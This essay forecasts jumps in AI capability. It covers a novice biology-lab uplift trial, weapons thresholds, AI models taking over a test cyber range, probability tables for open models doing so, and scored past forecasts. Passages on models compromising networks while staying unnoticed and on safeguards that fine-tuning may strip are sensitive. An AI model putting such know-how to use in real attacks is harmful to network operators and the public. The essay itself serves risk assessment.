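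The report also uses the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of similar questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. The human comparison scores come from experts who each answered only questions in their own field. A model can therefore beat those scores without knowing more than the experts in every field. Neither test measures whether a person could carry out a model's advice.

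### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured that directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either only the internet or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Participants received goals but no instructions. Their five tasks stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

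| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Same task, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main result could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had planned for 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish and 18.8 percent of the others, and experts had also expected much higher rates than the trial found. With only nine successes in total, the trial was likely to miss a moderate effect. It had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

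The trial rules out a very large effect for these models and users. If AI had raised the true completion rate to 20 percent, four or fewer of 77 people would succeed in less than one in 1,000 such trials. But at a true rate of 10 percent, that would happen in about one trial in nine. The 95 percent interval for the main result runs from a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate.

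Hong and colleagues got a more precise estimate by combining all five tasks. It suggests that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reached a late step had also completed the earlier ones.

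The points where people got stuck are more useful for predicting later models. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which was expected to be difficult because so much of the skill is unwritten. Participants often cited YouTube as their most helpful resource, and demonstrations may have supplied some of what texts leave out. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models and specialised software could reduce these informational errors even if users' manual skills did not improve.

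The trial can't show how newer models would perform, or how much skilled users could get from the old ones. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one process. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

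Researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this trial had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's safety policy has one threshold for models that could help people make non-novel chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for novel weapons. This resembles the difference between using stored patterns and going beyond them. A model can draw on methods that people have already worked out and partly written down for a known weapon, but it would have to combine or extend what it knows for a new one.

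The match isn't exact. A person using a known method still runs into problems that no text describes, so even the lower threshold involves some reasoning. A new weapon might also need only an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts. Claude's contribution to the Riemann proof shows how far such recombination can go, though no program can check a biological design the way a computer could check that proof.

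In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

The cyber results support that doubt. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected Zero Energy to last much longer, but models solved it the first time AISI tested them. The test measured the change only after the models existed. Tests for novel biological weapons have the further problem that no correct answers are known, and nobody can safely make a weapon to check whether a plan works. Evaluators have to use harmless substitutes or ask experts whether a plan looks workable, and experts may fail to recognise a workable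 one unlike anything they know.

A threshold also describes what a model can do, which can differ from what the public can get it to do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Forecasters should state whether they assume safeguards are on or off.

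### Does a dangerous system have to generalise well?

The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that a model can fail on unfamiliar cases and still be dangerous. Its example is a fortress, a chess position in which one side has fewer pieces but the other can't break through. A person can quickly see that such a game is a draw, but Stockfish may evaluate the position as winning for the side with more pieces, because the draw lies too many moves ahead for its search. Stockfish would still beat any human player, since it is rated about 3700 and the human record is 2882. By the same reasoning, an AI system could win a conflict with people while remaining worse than them at some tasks.

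A commenter objected that fortresses are rare and that Stockfish's developers could probably fix the problem if they accepted a slightly weaker engine overall. That makes the weakness less fundamental, but it doesn't undermine the argument, which depends only on a strong system having a weakness that hasn't been fixed.

The Go results are a more serious difficulty, because KataGo was just as dominant until an opponent searched for its weaknesses. A narrow weakness is harmless only if opponents can't find it or can't create the positions that expose it. Stockfish's opponents usually can't force a fortress, but KataGo's opponents could get it to build the ring of stones it misjudged.

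The argument is therefore strongest when the system's users choose the cases, as criminals do when they pick which networks to attack. People making a biological weapon have less choice, because they must complete each necessary step before going on to the next. Another method sometimes avoids a step, but a model's average score on biology questions won't show whether one does. So forecasters should give more weight to a model's best results when forecasting cyberattacks, and to the unavoidable step where it performs worst when forecasting biological weapons.

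### Forecast for cyberattacks

The question is when an openly downloadable model will take over Zero Energy in at least half of its runs, with the range set up as it was for the OpenAI models. On December 5, 2026, reasonable probabilities are:

| By the end of | Probability |
|---|---|
| February 2027 | 10% |
| June 2027 | 50% |
| December 2027 | 80% |
| March 2028 | 90% |

The 80 percent range thus runs from the end of February 2027 to the end of March 2028. AISI had published another test of GPT-6 Astra by September 28, 2026. Adding the recent gap of four to seven months to that date gives late January to late April 2027, and adding the older gap of six to ten months gives late March to late July. The range extends later because the jump may be hard to copy and developers may decide not to release the weights of such a model.

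The Last Ones, an easier range, offers an early check. Mythos Preview first completed it in April 2026, so if the recent gap held, an open model should have matched it between August and November. If the best open models still can't complete it, the dates in the table should be several months later. The dates should also be later if success rates fall sharply once AISI corrects the router settings. They should be earlier if another company's model solves Zero Energy soon, since that would suggest the method is spreading, or if the cost of a successful run keeps falling as fast as it did between the two OpenAI models.

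Zero Energy had no people or AI systems responding to the attack, so a second forecast should cover a network that is actively defended. If a public body tests models on such a network, and it is otherwise as well secured as Zero Energy, there is about a 75 percent chance that some model, open or closed, will take it over in at least half of its runs by the end of 2027. New evidence in the next few months could move that figure to between 50 and 90 percent. Evidence that defenders can shut the models out within minutes would lower it the most, because the models need hours to form and test their ideas and must remain unnoticed while they do. The NCSC has found current AI attacks noisy and easy to detect, so evidence that models can work quietly would raise the figure.

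The NCSC has published a forecast of actual harm. In its annual review in November, it judged that AI-powered malware was likely to hit British infrastructure by 2028 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Scoring that forecast will require definitions of "AI-powered" and "hit", because a failed attack by a person who used a chatbot might or might not count. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, expects the rise in incidents to come from old, long-tolerated flaws, which he says attackers can now find at a much larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Harm could therefore rise a great deal even if open models take longer than expected to solve Zero Energy.

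### Forecast for biological weapons

Suppose researchers repeat the beginners' trial in December 2027, with enough participants and the best models available then, again without safeguards. The first forecast is of the factor by which AI would raise the share of people who complete the core tasks.

| | Probability | Increase over internet alone | Share completing, if 6.6% do so without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
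| Smooth growth | 55% | 1 to 2.5 times | 7–17% |
| Jump | 35% | 2.5 to 8 times | 17–53% |
| Outside both ranges | 10% | Below 1 or above 8 times | Below 7% or above 53% |

The range for smooth growth starts from the trial's combined estimate of 1.4 and allows for better models. A jump has a fairly high probability because wrong information caused much of the trouble with DNA assembly, and models have improved a lot since mid-2025. If one step stops most people, removing it could raise the completion rate quickly. Smooth growth is still more likely because beginners would need to learn manual skills and would lose days to each failed attempt.

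The best evidence for a higher forecast would be a small trial showing that beginners with current models now get the DNA task right. It would cost less than repeating the whole trial and would test the most important step. AI guidance through a camera could also raise the forecast, since it might replace some of what people learned from videos. A null result from a trial with several hundred people and 2026 models should lower the forecast substantially. A higher score on the Virology Capabilities Test should hardly change it, because models had already beaten the experts on that test when the 2025 trial found little benefit.

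In the second forecast, there is about a 40 percent chance that by December 31, 2027, a leading developer will announce that it treats one of its models as having reached a threshold for novel biological weapons. Given what might happen in the next few months, a plausible range is 20 to 60 percent. Developers do sometimes declare that a model has reached a high threshold, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" rating for cyber. A developer might also make the announcement as a precaution, because it can no longer rule out that the model could help create such weapons. An announcement is therefore more likely than proof that the model has this ability.

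This forecast should rise with evidence that models help trained biologists create new designs that work. Harmless projects, such as designing new enzymes, could provide that evidence. The forecast should also rise if automated laboratories get faster, because models would then get the quick feedback they already have in mathematics and programming. It should fall if models keep producing designs that look promising but fail in the laboratory.

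Safeguards affect who can use the ability more than whether it exists. In October 2026, AISI found that removing dangerous material from training data was an effective safeguard in open protein models, but that it may not survive further training. Forecasters assessing the danger from open models should therefore not assume that filtering will last.

None of these figures is the probability of an attack, which also depends on how many people want to carry one out, whether they can get materials and whether anyone stops them.

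## Checking the method against past forecasts

Nobody can score the forecasts about cyberattacks and biological weapons before 2027. But since the 1950s, people have based predictions about AI on how experts think, and some of those predictions can be scored now. Famous forecasts are not a fair sample, so they are better evidence of what mistakes forecasters make than of how often they make them.

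### A chess champion by 1968

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Their own programs used rules of thumb to search for solutions, and Simon and Newell thought people solved problems in much the same way.

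Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after the 1968 deadline. The theorem came about as late, in 1996, when a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s. Someone with a stricter idea of "important" might not count any theorem before the results of 2026, which would make the prediction 58 years late.

Simon and Newell were right about what computers could do but badly wrong about when. Simon and Gilmartin's later estimate that a chess master has at least 10,000 chunks helps explain why. The programs of 1958 had almost none, and computers were far too slow to make up for that by searching. Deep Blue later made up for much of the gap by searching on hardware far faster than any available in 1958.

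A forecaster who waited for ratings of chess programs, which Simon and Newell did not have, could have done much better. The best human players in 1983 were rated about 2700, and a line through the ratings of Mac Hack and Belle reaches that level in 1993. It reaches Kasparov's later rating of 2800 in 1995.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized predictions like theirs in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that a strong chess player sees at once which part of the board matters, without following rules. He and his brother Stuart later described how learners start with rules and drop them as they gain experience, which agrees well with Klein's findings among fire officers. Their account also gave a good reason to doubt expert systems, which were programs built from rules that specialists described in interviews. Many of these systems failed on cases their rules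 didn't cover.

Dreyfus went wrong where he treated a fact about people as a limit on computers. Deep Blue won without seeing the board as a master does, and neural networks later learned to recognise good moves without anyone writing down the rules. Dreyfus, who lost to the chess program Mac Hack in 1967, protested that he had only reported how badly the programs of 1965 played. In the 1980s he and his brother took neural networks more seriously but doubted that a network could generalise as people do without a human body and human needs. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against that doubt. The doubt looks more reasonable for laboratory work, where much of the skill is in the eye and hand.

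Simon and Newell expected computers to succeed by thinking like people, while Dreyfus expected them to fail because they couldn't think that way. A computer may do a task differently from human experts, so studying the experts shows a forecaster only one way to do it.

### Sotala's argument for very fast growth

Simon and Newell set a date. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a paper published in 2017, asked whether anything rules out an early one. He was answering critics who thought that an unpredictable world limits how useful intelligence can be. Weather forecasts, for example, get worse with every extra day, because small errors in the measurements grow. Sotala agreed that such limits exist but saw no reason to think that people are close to them. His argument goes roughly like this:

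1. Human expertise consists of a large store of patterns and the ability to use them in mental simulation, which means working out in one's head how a situation will develop.
2. People can simulate very little at once, typically about three causes and six steps, according to Klein. An AI system with more working memory could simulate much more, and could follow several lines of thought in parallel.
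3. AI can also find patterns that people miss, so it may be able to predict things that people can't. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology.
4. Learning requires feedback, but existing material can supply it. Chess players improve by guessing the next move in a grandmaster's published game and then looking it up. An AI system could learn mathematics and software security largely this way, and use what it learned to write better software for itself.
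5. Human intelligence is held back by things like the size of the birth canal and the energy the brain uses. It would be a coincidence if more intelligence stopped being useful at exactly that point.
6. So there is no known minimum for how long an AI system would need to become superhuman, and very fast growth can't be ruled out.

To support the second step, Sotala pointed to people who simulate slightly better than others. Klein describes a professor who predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to market reforms, using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. Less expert people considered two of these and mostly followed their political leanings. The professor expected unemployment to rise faster than it did because he hadn't foreseen how cautious the government would be about closing plants. Adding that factor might have improved his model considerably.

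### What happened to each claim

The claim about mathematics has held up best. Sotala wrote that theorem-proving programs can tell which steps are valid but not which are worth taking, and suggested combining them with intuition learned from worked proofs. Claude and Lean had similar roles in the work on the Riemann hypothesis. The claim about software security has held up nearly as well, since OpenAI's models took over Zero Energy without help. However, that result doesn't show how much the models had learned from existing material and how much from practice on running systems.

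The claim about simulation is only partly right so far. Language models have followed a procedure for a million steps on the Tower of Hanoi, but people had divided up the task for them. On the strangest chess boards, GPT-5 still lost the equivalent of a piece per move. Sotala also expected slower progress in fields that need new experiments. The beginners' trial in biology fits this, though it is only one trial.

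In games, AI capabilities have grown within days. In December 2017, AlphaZero went from knowing only the rules of chess to beating Stockfish after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. Few other fields give feedback as fast and certain as games do.

Growth has been much slower outside games. METR's newest doubling time for software tasks is 3.6 months, so time horizons grow by about 4.5 percent a week. At that pace, it would take about 20 months to go from tasks that take a person a work week to tasks that take a work year, a 50-fold increase. Doing it in two weeks would require progress 44 times as fast.

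This doesn't refute Sotala, who was mainly asking what could happen once AI was good enough to improve its own software. The best evidence on that question is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That is a large effect, but far smaller than 44-fold.

### From "no known lower bound" to "plausible"

In an early version of the paper, Sotala concluded that AI could become a dominant actor within "mere days or weeks", or at least that this was plausible. It was plausible in the sense that nobody had shown it to be impossible. But the earlier steps don't show that it was likely enough to plan for, which needs a separate argument.

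Suppose a forecaster knows only that the change will take between one day and 30 years. If every day in that period is equally likely, the chance that it takes less than a month is about 0.3 percent. If every tenfold range is equally likely, so that one to ten days is as likely as 100 to 1,000, the chance is about 37 percent. Both assumptions are reasonable ways to express ignorance, but the resulting probabilities differ by a factor of more than 100. To choose between them, the forecaster has to know something about how long the steps take, such as training a new model or running an experiment.

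Sotala changed the conclusion during review. It no longer mentions days or weeks, and makes the speed of growth depend on how fast better algorithms and hardware become available. Growth could be very fast if it only took scaling up what had already worked, and slower if it took new ideas. This claim is much better because a forecaster can check which of the two is happening.

A claim that fast growth "can't be ruled out" is impossible to score, because it stays true if growth is slow and looks prescient if growth is fast. It needs a probability and a date to be a forecast.

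### Simple failures in 2025

Eight years later, Sotala (2025) used the idea of stored patterns to argue for caution about AI progress. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, he collected simple tasks at which leading language models failed. He took the failures as strong evidence that current methods wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle new problems as broadly as people do.

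One task was to find the shortest way to rearrange six pieces in a sliding puzzle on a three-by-three board. The models made illegal moves, lost track of pieces and called their answers optimal without justification. GPT-4.5 gave a minimum of 30 moves, when the real minimum is 15. But when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable method and then wrote a program that found the right answer.

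Other failures came from writing. In a story about federal agents investigating a haunted hospital, Claude had them pose as health inspectors, though they had the authority to walk in. In another, a character left an item in her jacket, put the jacket in a closet and later touched the item in her pocket. Sotala thought the models were applying a familiar pattern without checking whether it fitted. In Klein's model, they recognised a situation and acted, but didn't imagine the result first. *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers*, a forum post from October 2025, gives a similar account and calls the behaviour "sleepwalking".

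Sotala also wrote in advance that if later models succeeded at every one of these tasks, it would not change his mind at all. He had a good reason, since developers could easily train models on the examples he had published. But failure can't be evidence for a view unless success is evidence against it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AGI needs a breakthrough. She expects a model to fail a new task 90 percent of the time if AGI needs one, and 60 percent of the time if it doesn't. A failure should then raise her estimate to 60 percent, and a success should lower it to 20 percent. She should ignore a success only if the developers trained the model on that very task.

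Sotala's prediction was really about other tasks. In the comments, he said he expected models to learn the published examples but keep failing in puzzling ways at important things they hadn't been trained on. That prediction is fair but very loose, because any single odd mistake seems to confirm it, and people make odd mistakes too.

### Unreliable or unable

One commenter who had been researching the question replied that it is very hard to tell whether a model can't generalise or is just unreliable. Language models are bad at keeping track of a game board, but they had been getting better at it with each release. The commenter had earlier chosen the strongest examples of tasks that language models couldn't do, and four months later the models had improved dramatically on them. Sotala answered that people have also been wrong in the other direction, since they keep announcing that the newest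 model has stopped making this kind of mistake, and it never has.

A single failed attempt can't show whether a model lacks an ability or is just unreliable. If a model gets each of 15 moves right 90 percent of the time, it will solve the whole puzzle only about 21 percent of the time, so any one attempt will probably fail. Even 20 failures in a row would only suggest that its success rate is below about 14 percent. The location of the failures is more informative. An unreliable model makes mistakes in different places and does better on shorter versions of the puzzle, while a model that lacks a necessary ability fails at the same point every time, no matter how many attempts it gets.

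It also helps to try the task under the same conditions as a language model. Another commenter solved the sliding puzzle by writing only text, without drawing or copying anything. He got the right answer but repeatedly lost track of the pieces, and was only 80 percent sure of the result.

Commenters soon tried some of the tasks on other models.

| Task | Models that failed | Other results |
|---|---|---|
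| Sliding puzzle | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 | o1 and o3 solved it by writing a search program. o4-mini also found 15 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right search, didn't run it and answered 23. |
| Tic-tac-toe, without losing the same way repeatedly | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 | GPT-5 still lost. With reasoning switched on, it blocked the usual trap and won. |
| Simple rules about the length or form of a reply | Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, GPT models up to 4o | GPT-4.5 passed one brief test. Claude Opus 4, checking someone else's messages, said that messages under ten sentences broke a limit of ten. |

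The o1 model was already available when Sotala wrote, so part of the apparent limit came from his choice of model. The puzzle has only 60,480 possible arrangements, which a short program can search almost instantly. Current models should solve it easily, since the ones that took over Zero Energy built and repaired their own tools.

Models were still making basic mistakes in early 2026. *Opus 4.6's Simple Reasoning Errors in the Wild* describes recurring errors in Claude Opus 4.6's work that a good high school student would notice. In March, Willison (2026) quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth's announcement that the same model had just solved an open problem Knuth had worked on for several weeks. A model's basic mistakes are therefore poor evidence that it can't discover something new.

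Sotala had expected models to keep improving on tests while producing few new results, but their new results in mathematics in 2026 proved him wrong. He had also expected them to generalise poorly outside fields where a program can check the answers, and he may still be right about that. For example, when METR asked models to design useful tests, none of the designs were good enough.

GPT-4.5 had disappointed Sotala, but to his credit he wrote that he would reconsider if larger models began to generalise better again at the old rate. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026, which is weak evidence that this has happened, because loss doesn't measure generalisation directly. Sotala had also been 70 percent confident that reasoning models wouldn't change his conclusion. When a commenter questioned this, he quickly thought of ways to train a model to check its own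 work, such as having it go through its instructions one by one, and cut his confidence to 30 percent at most.

### Evidence that would settle it

The best test would use new, unpublished tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the published ones. Suppose last year's model failed 40 of 100 tasks in each set, and this year's model fails only five of the published ones. If it still fails 35 of the new ones, developers have mostly fixed the known examples. If it fails eight, it has improved at this kind of task in general. The new tasks should include coaching and fiction as well as puzzles, because puzzles are the easiest to train on.

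Both sides should also agree beforehand on what counts as a breakthrough. Reasoning models, long-term memory and a new way of training could all count, or none of them could. If the two sides wait until afterwards to decide, someone who said breakthroughs were needed can call whatever worked a breakthrough, and someone who said they weren't can call it ordinary progress.

### How far to trust forecasters

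Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition requires valid cues and enough opportunity to learn them. These conditions apply to forecasters as well as to fire officers, but forecasters of AI jumps do poorly on both. Nobody has tested the early signs of a jump on many cases, and most forecasters have seen only a few jumps, each with a different cause. A strong feeling that a jump is near or far off therefore deserves little trust, even from someone who knows the field well.

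Forecasters can become skilled when they get enough feedback. Sotala describes Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. One question was whether Greece would stay in the EU until June 2012. Tetlock reports the forecasters' accuracy as a Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

2 × (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.5. After the first year, the project's best forecasters averaged 0.25 and the rest of its forecasters 0.37. After the second, the best averaged 0.07, about what someone would get by always giving 81 percent to the outcome that then occurred. Some of that improvement may be due to easier questions.

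A person who forecasts once a year whether a jump will happen gets far less feedback. If she says 30 percent every year and that is the true probability, there is still a 15 percent chance that she will see one jump or none in ten years. She could easily have the same record if the true probability were 10 percent.

### A milestone five years early

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported predictions by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Most participants predicted that an AI model would first match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey and before the institute published the results.

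The mistake mattered because the participants thought reaching the milestone would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the annual risk of one with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if models reached the milestone. Anyone who relied on the predicted date would have planned for the lower figure for at least five more years.

A forecaster who considered what the test consists of might have made a more accurate forecast. People have already encountered and described many of the problems it asks about, and a model can read far more of those descriptions than any virologist can. But this reasoning benefits from hindsight.

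### The opposite mistake

A later forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of the trial in which beginners tried to complete three core laboratory tasks.

| Median forecast of the share who would complete all three tasks | Internet only | With AI |
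|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, although they know the work best. This could partly be chance, because there were so few of them. They may also get little feedback on how well they predict beginners' success, because they do the tasks themselves but seldom see untrained people attempt them alone without instructions.

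The two surveys suggest that people underestimated how well models would answer written questions and overestimated how much those answers would help in the lab. A forecaster therefore can't correct for experts' mistakes by always moving their dates earlier, or always later. The difference between written knowledge and unwritten skill would explain both errors, but two cases are very few, and the explanation came after the results.

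After learning the result, 65 of the participants answered again. They expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Half the answers for 2026 fell between 6 and 7.5 percent. Parry and colleagues also saw greater agreement in their forecasts of biological risk. But agreement is a poor measure of accuracy. In a group of 77, only exactly five successes would give a rate between 6 and 7.5 percent, and even if the true rate were 7 percent, that would happen less than 20 percent of the time. The forecasts also leave little room for a jump like the one on the virology test that had surprised experts a year earlier.

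Forecasters can get more of the feedback they lack by making many small forecasts. Before each new model comes out, the engineer with the pump model could predict its score on 20 types of fault, with a probability for each, and compute her Brier score afterwards. With four models a year, she would have 80 scored forecasts after a year. She would learn whether events she gives a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time, and for which types of fault she can trust her intuition, though the forecasts wouldn't prove that she can foresee a jump.
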